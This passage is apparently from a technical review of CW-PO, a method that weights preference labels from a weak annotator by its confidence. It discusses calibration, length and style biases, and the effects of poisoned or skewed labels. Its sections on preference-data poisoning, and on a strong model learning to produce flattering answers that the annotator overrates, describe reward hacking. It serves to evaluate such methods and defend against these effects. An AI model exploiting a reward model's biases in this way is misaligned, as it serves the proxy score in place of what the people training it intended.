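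| Tying balloons to a neighbour's dog so that it flies away | Get proper training first | "I'm not very good at balloon launchers" | 0.9147 |

In the appetite pair, the weak model's choice is clearly better because the user asked about foods. In the tax pair, neither answer is good. Both seem to respond to a later question in the conversation, probably about where to find a form, and neither addresses the user's wish to evade tax. In the dog pair, the weak model prefers an answer that treats a cruel plan as a matter of training.

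Afzali and colleagues conclude that pairs like these deserve large weights because their answers are easy to tell apart. But two answers can be easy to tell apart without one being better. If the weak model were nearly certain about the tax pair, weighting by its margin would push the strong model towards a short, unhelpful reply almost as strongly as DPO does.

The weights also suggest overconfidence. A weight of 0.9999 implies that the label is wrong once in 20,000 cases. If all 49,500 pairs had that weight and the weak model were calibrated to human labels, its labels would differ from the human ones on only two or three pairs. With a weight of 0.9995, they would differ on about twelve. The researchers say they picked their examples "manually and randomly" from the disagreements, and two of the four high-weight examples have weights this extreme. They may have favoured striking cases,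 and some of the human labels are poor, so the examples are a reason to run the full check but can't replace it.

### How well calibrated reward models are

Published calibration results for other reward models range from good to very bad. The most relevant come from *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. *RewardUQ* trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench. The ECE was below 10 points with every method. The smaller model, which is almost the same size as CW-PO's Qwen annotator, gave probabilities that clustered around 50% and was slightly overconfident on the pairs where it was most certain.

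That is encouraging for CW-PO, but *RewardUQ* trained its models more carefully. It used one pass through the data and chose settings that kept the ECE below 5 points on validation data. CW-PO trains its weak models for five passes and does not select them for calibration.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that wrong rankings can have very large margins. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model for eight passes over HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people also rated how much better one answer was. On RewardBench, the model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, with an average margin of 3.8 and some as large as 20. In CW-PO, a margin of 3.8 would give a wrong label a weight of 0.96.

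Their own method learns thresholds that divide score gaps into levels such as "slightly better" and "better". After the same eight passes, it made 282 errors, with an average margin of 0.5 and none above 2.5. The smaller margins may partly reflect scale, because the method penalises large thresholds, which probably shrinks the margins of correct labels too. The drop in errors is a real gain either way, but the method needs graded ratings, which HH-RLHF lacks.

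A large model can still be poorly calibrated. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an ECE of 26.7 points for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 10.6 and 5.2 for two versions trained to predict a probability for each quality rating. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and found that the more accurate ones were usually better calibrated. The link was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, possibly because one small slip makes such an answer wrong without making it look much worse.

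Confidence usually carries some information about accuracy. *CAMEL* (2026) found that a judge's accuracy rose sharply with the gap in log-probability between its two possible verdicts. It measured this on training examples, which probably makes the judge look better than it is, but the results that Wang, Zheng and colleagues got by sorting HH-RLHF pairs by score gap are consistent with it. Most likely, larger margins in CW-PO do mean more reliable labels, but reliability rises less steeply than C does.

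### Temperature scaling

If so, there is a simple repair. Temperature scaling divides every margin by a constant T before applying the sigmoid, so the weight becomes

C = tanh( m / (2T) )

Researchers choose the T that best predicts human labels on pairs the weak model has not trained on. A T above 1 lowers all the weights. For example, if labels with a margin of 5 are right only 80% of the time, T should be about 3.6. The weight at that margin then falls from 0.99 to 0.60, and the tax pair's weight falls from 0.9999 to 0.88. Fitting T would also replace the accidental scale of the weak model's scores with one fitted to data. About a thousand of the 21,000 human-labelled pairs would probably be enough.

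Because T is a single number, it can't correct a model that is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about cooking. Isotonic regression is more flexible. As *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes it, the method fits a step function that never decreases, so it can stretch some ranges of scores and compress others. But it needs more data, and it still gives two pairs with the same margin the same weight, whatever they are about.

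Neither repair changes which answer has the higher score, so the wrong labels stay wrong. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives an extreme example from models that compare machine-learning programs without running them. One model, Kev-9B, had an average confidence of 89% but was right 54.5% of the time. Temperature scaling fixed its ECE but left its accuracy unchanged. Even among the 23% of comparisons where it was most confident, it was right only 63.5% of the time. Calibrated weights for an annotator like this would correctly be close to 0, which would leave very little to learn from in training.

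Afsharrad and colleagues also found that correcting a reward model after training has limits. They froze the scores of three finished reward models and fitted thresholds to predict how strongly people preferred one answer over the other. The best of the three came within one level of the human rating on 49% of test pairs, compared with 72.5% for a model that learned scores and thresholds together.

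### Length and style

A bias is more dangerous than general overconfidence because it pushes many labels in the same direction. Suppose the weak model adds one point for every 100 words. A 100-word answer is better than a 400-word answer by half a point on content, but the longer one gets three more points for length. The weak model then prefers the worse answer by a margin of 2.5, and the pair gets a weight of 0.85.

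These mistakes don't cancel over many pairs, whereas the noise argument for weighting depends on mistakes being independent, so that they partly cancel. C also increases the effect of these mistakes, because the pairs with the greatest difference in length would have the largest margins and therefore the most influence.

Such biases are common in reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies preferences for long answers, many paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence of others, including preferences for answers that agree with the user and for the style of particular models. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) tested four leading reward models on questions with several equally good answers and found that they gave those answers different scores. In CW-PO, such score differences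 would turn ties into labels with positive weights.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) compared correct answers to mathematics questions with wordier versions of the same answers. A reward model built on DeBERTa, an older language model, preferred the wordier versions, while some newer reward models overcorrected and penalised them. The OpenAssistant model that judged the TL;DR summaries is also built on DeBERTa, which adds to the concern that CW-PO's annotator and judge share a bias.

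Comparing C with human agreement would not reveal a bias that the weak model shares with people. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate that length is a dominant style factor in crowdsourced votes, so a weak model could predict those votes well by counting words. A better test is to run the annotator on pairs where style and preference conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a benchmark of such pairs, drawn from human votes on chatbot answers, in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. If a CW-PO annotator gave high weights to its wrong labels on these pairs, style would be the likely reason.

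Removing one bias may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several surface features at once, and that correcting one shifts training pressure to the others. An annotator that no longer rewards length could still reward bold text or a confident tone.

### Skewed and poisoned human labels

Afzali and colleagues tested what happens when the human labels don't represent the intended goal. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on different mixes of harmlessness and helpfulness pairs, then used each resulting model to label the same balanced set for Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives gold reward accuracy (GRA) in per cent.

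| Human-labelled pairs | Harmless, CW-DPO | Harmless, WS-DPO | Helpful, CW-DPO | Helpful, WS-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 60.5 | 57.1 | 63.6 | 58.9 |
| 80% harmless, 20% helpful | 61.6 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 54.8 |
| 20% harmless, 80% helpful | 56.1 | 52.2 | 67.1 | 62.4 |

Both methods' results followed the mix of labels. With mostly helpfulness labels, harmlessness fell by 4.4 points for CW-DPO and 4.9 points for WS-DPO, and helpfulness rose by 3.5 points for both. The researchers describe WS-DPO as substantially more sensitive, but the changes differ by at most 1.1 points between the methods, which is well within chance for single runs. CW-DPO kept its usual advantage, scoring higher in all six comparisons, but its weights offered little extra protection against the skew.

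A weak model trained mostly on helpfulness labels may score a detailed answer to a dangerous request far above a refusal. Its margin measures confidence in the preferences it has learned, whether or not they are the intended ones.

The second test was a deliberate attack. The researchers mixed helpfulness labels with harmlessness pairs that marked the harmful answer as chosen, and picked pairs with large reward gaps to make the attack stronger. The strong model then trained on helpfulness pairs and some harmlessness pairs, with labels from the poisoned annotator. This table gives the strong model's GRA on harmlessness prompts.

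| Poisoned share | CW-DPO | WS-DPO | CW-DPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69.3 | 70.1 | −0.8 |
| 10% | 67.1 | 66.0 | 1.1 |
| 15% | 65.7 | 64.7 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 65.1 | 62.2 | 2.9 |

Harmlessness fell by 4.2 points with weighting and by 7.9 without it. The poison probably did damage, because the decline is steady in both columns. The evidence that weighting limits this damage is weaker, because it rests mainly on the difference at 20%. The table also has no result without poison, so it doesn't show the full effect of the attack.

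Weighting could plausibly help here. If poisoned labels conflict with other things the weak model has learned, its margins on harmful requests may shrink, and C would reduce the influence of those pairs. But the two methods also train their annotators differently, and the Bradley–Terry annotator may be harder to poison. The weights on the harmful pairs would help decide between these explanations, but Afzali and colleagues don't report them. They report that the annotator contradicted the human labels more often as the poisoned share grew. With enough consistently poisoned labels, the annotator would presumably become confident in the harmful answers, and weighting would then strengthen the attack.

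### New answers during training

In the main experiments, the strong model trains on a fixed dataset of existing answers. In online DPO, it writes two new answers to each prompt during training, an annotator chooses between them, and the model trains on that choice before writing more. Developers often prefer online DPO because the model gets feedback on its current behaviour.

Afzali and colleagues tried online training with Qwen2.5-3B. They used either their weak model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, or a separate reward model that also has 0.5 billion parameters. The table gives GRA in per cent:

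| Annotator and weighting | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model, equal weights | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Weak model, equal weights | 56.3 | 44.1 |
| Weak model, weighted by C | 55.1 | 46.2 |

The weak model failed badly as an online annotator. On TL;DR, training made the summaries worse more often than better. The differences of 20 to 30 points between the two annotators are far too large to be chance. Both annotators are the same size, so a small model can do this job with suitable training. Weighting made almost no difference.

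Afzali and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, meaning that the weak model has to judge answers unlike those it learned from. The answers in HH-RLHF came from language models of 2022 or earlier, and Qwen2.5-3B writes differently. As evidence, they converted answers into vectors with BERT, reduced these to two dimensions and plotted them. Qwen's answers occupied a different region from the chosen answers in the dataset. The plot suggests that the text changed, but it doesn't measure how much less accurate the weak model became. Having people label a few hundred pairs of Qwen's answers would measure that directly.

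The shift can't be the full explanation, because the separate reward model also stayed fixed while the strong model changed. The reward model may have been trained on a broader or more recent set of answers, but the researchers don't describe its training data. Two answers from the same model are probably also closer in quality than two answers in a dataset, which makes them harder to label.

Online training also has a feedback loop, because the strong model writes the answers that the weak model labels. A label that wrongly rewards flattery leads to more flattering answers, which the weak model can then reward, whereas a wrong label in a fixed dataset affects only one pair. The strong model can gradually learn to produce whatever the weak model overrates.

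In principle, C should have limited the damage by dropping for unfamiliar answers. The results suggest that it didn't drop selectively enough to help. Even if C had dropped for every new pair, training would have continued at nearly full speed, because the Adam optimizer largely cancels a uniform change in the pairs' weights. CW-PO can weight some pairs more than others, but it can't stop training when all the labels become unreliable.

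### Confidence on other datasets

These results also cast doubt on Afzali and colleagues' claim that developers can train an annotator once and keep reusing it. In nearly all of their experiments, the weak model labels pairs from the dataset it was trained on.

Research on a related task suggests that confidence often doesn't carry over. In *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used smaller models to predict whether a stronger model would answer a question correctly. A small added classifier made the prediction from the smaller model's internal representation of the question, without using the answer. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a question the strong model gets right receives a higher confidence than one it gets wrong. Chance is 50%.

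With Llama3-8B as the smaller model, the predictors' AUROC was 83.4% on TriviaQA and 64.3% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The predictors transferred poorly from one dataset to another and were weaker on questions that required a lot of reasoning. Their performance depended less on the smaller model's size than on how well its representations matched the pattern of the stronger model's successes. Zhu and colleagues recommend such predictors only for data similar to their training data.

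CW-PO's weak model might transfer better than a model that predicts whether an answer is correct, because it compares two answers and reads both in full. But the online results fit the same pattern, so repeating the calibration check on every new source of pairs before using the weights would be sensible.

### Answers beyond the weak model's understanding

A large change in style is easier to notice than a strong model's answers becoming too difficult for the weak model to judge. Suppose a strong model writes two programs, one with a subtle security flaw. If the weak model gives them similar scores, the pair gets a small weight and has little effect. But if the flawed program has tidier comments and a more confident explanation, the weak model may score it much higher. C would then be close to 1 for a label based only on presentation.

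On a hard technical comparison, Kev-9B's average confidence of 89% corresponds to a weight of 0.78, but its accuracy of 54.5% justifies only 0.09. ForeCritic, the model that *Predict the Reward, Not the World* proposes for this task, had an ECE of only 2.5 points before any rescaling. It was right 95% of the time on the 38% of pairs where its confidence exceeded 90%. A model's confidence can therefore be useful even on hard comparisons if its training suits the task.

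Measuring calibration requires correct answers, though. For programs, researchers can often get them by running tests. For a long legal argument or a research plan, people may be no better than the weak model at spotting the important difference between two responses, so checking the model against their labels could make a shared mistake look correct. Research on weak-to-strong generalization is meant to prepare for this situation, but CW-PO relies on the weak model's confidence alone and has no specific mechanism for handling it.

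### Retraining the annotator

Afzali and colleagues suggest updating the weak model continuously as the strong model changes, but leave this to future work. Developers could pause training at intervals, have people label some of the strong model's new answers, and retrain the weak model on them. They could refit the temperature at the same time, using labels they held back from the retraining.

There is only indirect evidence that this would work. The separate reward model's success shows that 0.5 billion parameters are enough for useful online labels, and the experiment with skewed mixes shows that changing the human labels changes the strong model's behaviour. The approach could also require many human labels. OPT-125M was noticeably less accurate with 10% of the human labels than with the usual 30%, and 10% of HH-RLHF is already about 7,000 pairs. Several rounds of that size would undo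 much of the reduction in human labelling that a weak annotator is supposed to provide, although later rounds might need fewer labels.

Starting from a better model may be cheaper, because somebody else has already paid for the preference labels used to train it. *RewardUQ* found that starting from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs made more difference than most choices of uncertainty method, especially for methods that leave the language model unchanged. An annotator built this way would, however, rely on many more preference labels than CW-PO counts.

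### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of trained scorers whose disagreement serves as a warning. Suppose four scorers give the tax pair margins of 9.9, 1, −2 and −4.9, where a negative margin favours the other answer. The average margin is 1, so the weight falls from 0.9999 to 0.46. A more conservative version also subtracts a penalty for the spread.

*RewardUQ* describes such a penalty. Each answer has an average score r and an uncertainty u, the standard deviation of the scorers' results, and the lowest plausible margin is

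m_low = (r₁ − k·u₁) − (r₂ + k·u₂)

where k sets the degree of caution. With a margin of 2, an uncertainty of 0.3 for each answer and k = 2, the lowest plausible margin is 0.8. Using it in the formula for C would halve the weight, from 0.76 to 0.38. Pairs with a negative result could get a weight of 0. One practical detail is that scorers can differ by a constant that has no effect on their preferences. *RewardUQ* therefore trains them to keep their scores centred on zero, since the constants would otherwise look like disagreement.

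That comparison includes 20 small scoring layers on one language model and eight separately adapted copies of the model. No method was best in every setting, and larger models tended to be more overconfident. The researchers did not train a strong model with any of these estimates, so their results support using ensembles to measure uncertainty but do not yet show that ensembles improve CW-PO.

Houliston and colleagues used an ensemble of adapted reward models to estimate the uncertainty of each answer in HH-RLHF, and included that uncertainty in the DPO loss for GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. Performance improved over ordinary DPO, both overall and on the prompts where the ensemble had been most uncertain. However, the paper is inconsistent about how the best version works. In a summary table, an uncertain answer's implicit reward is multiplied by a number below 1, but in the printed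 loss the number is above 1, which would make the first updates on uncertain answers larger. The result is promising for ensembles, but researchers would need to repeat it with a current model and a weak annotator.

Ensembles also help least with the biases that make large margins most misleading. If all the scorers learn from the same labels, and those labels favour long answers, they will agree that the longer answer is better. Training each scorer on labels from different people or with a different balance of answer lengths would make their disagreement more informative, but collecting the data would take more work.
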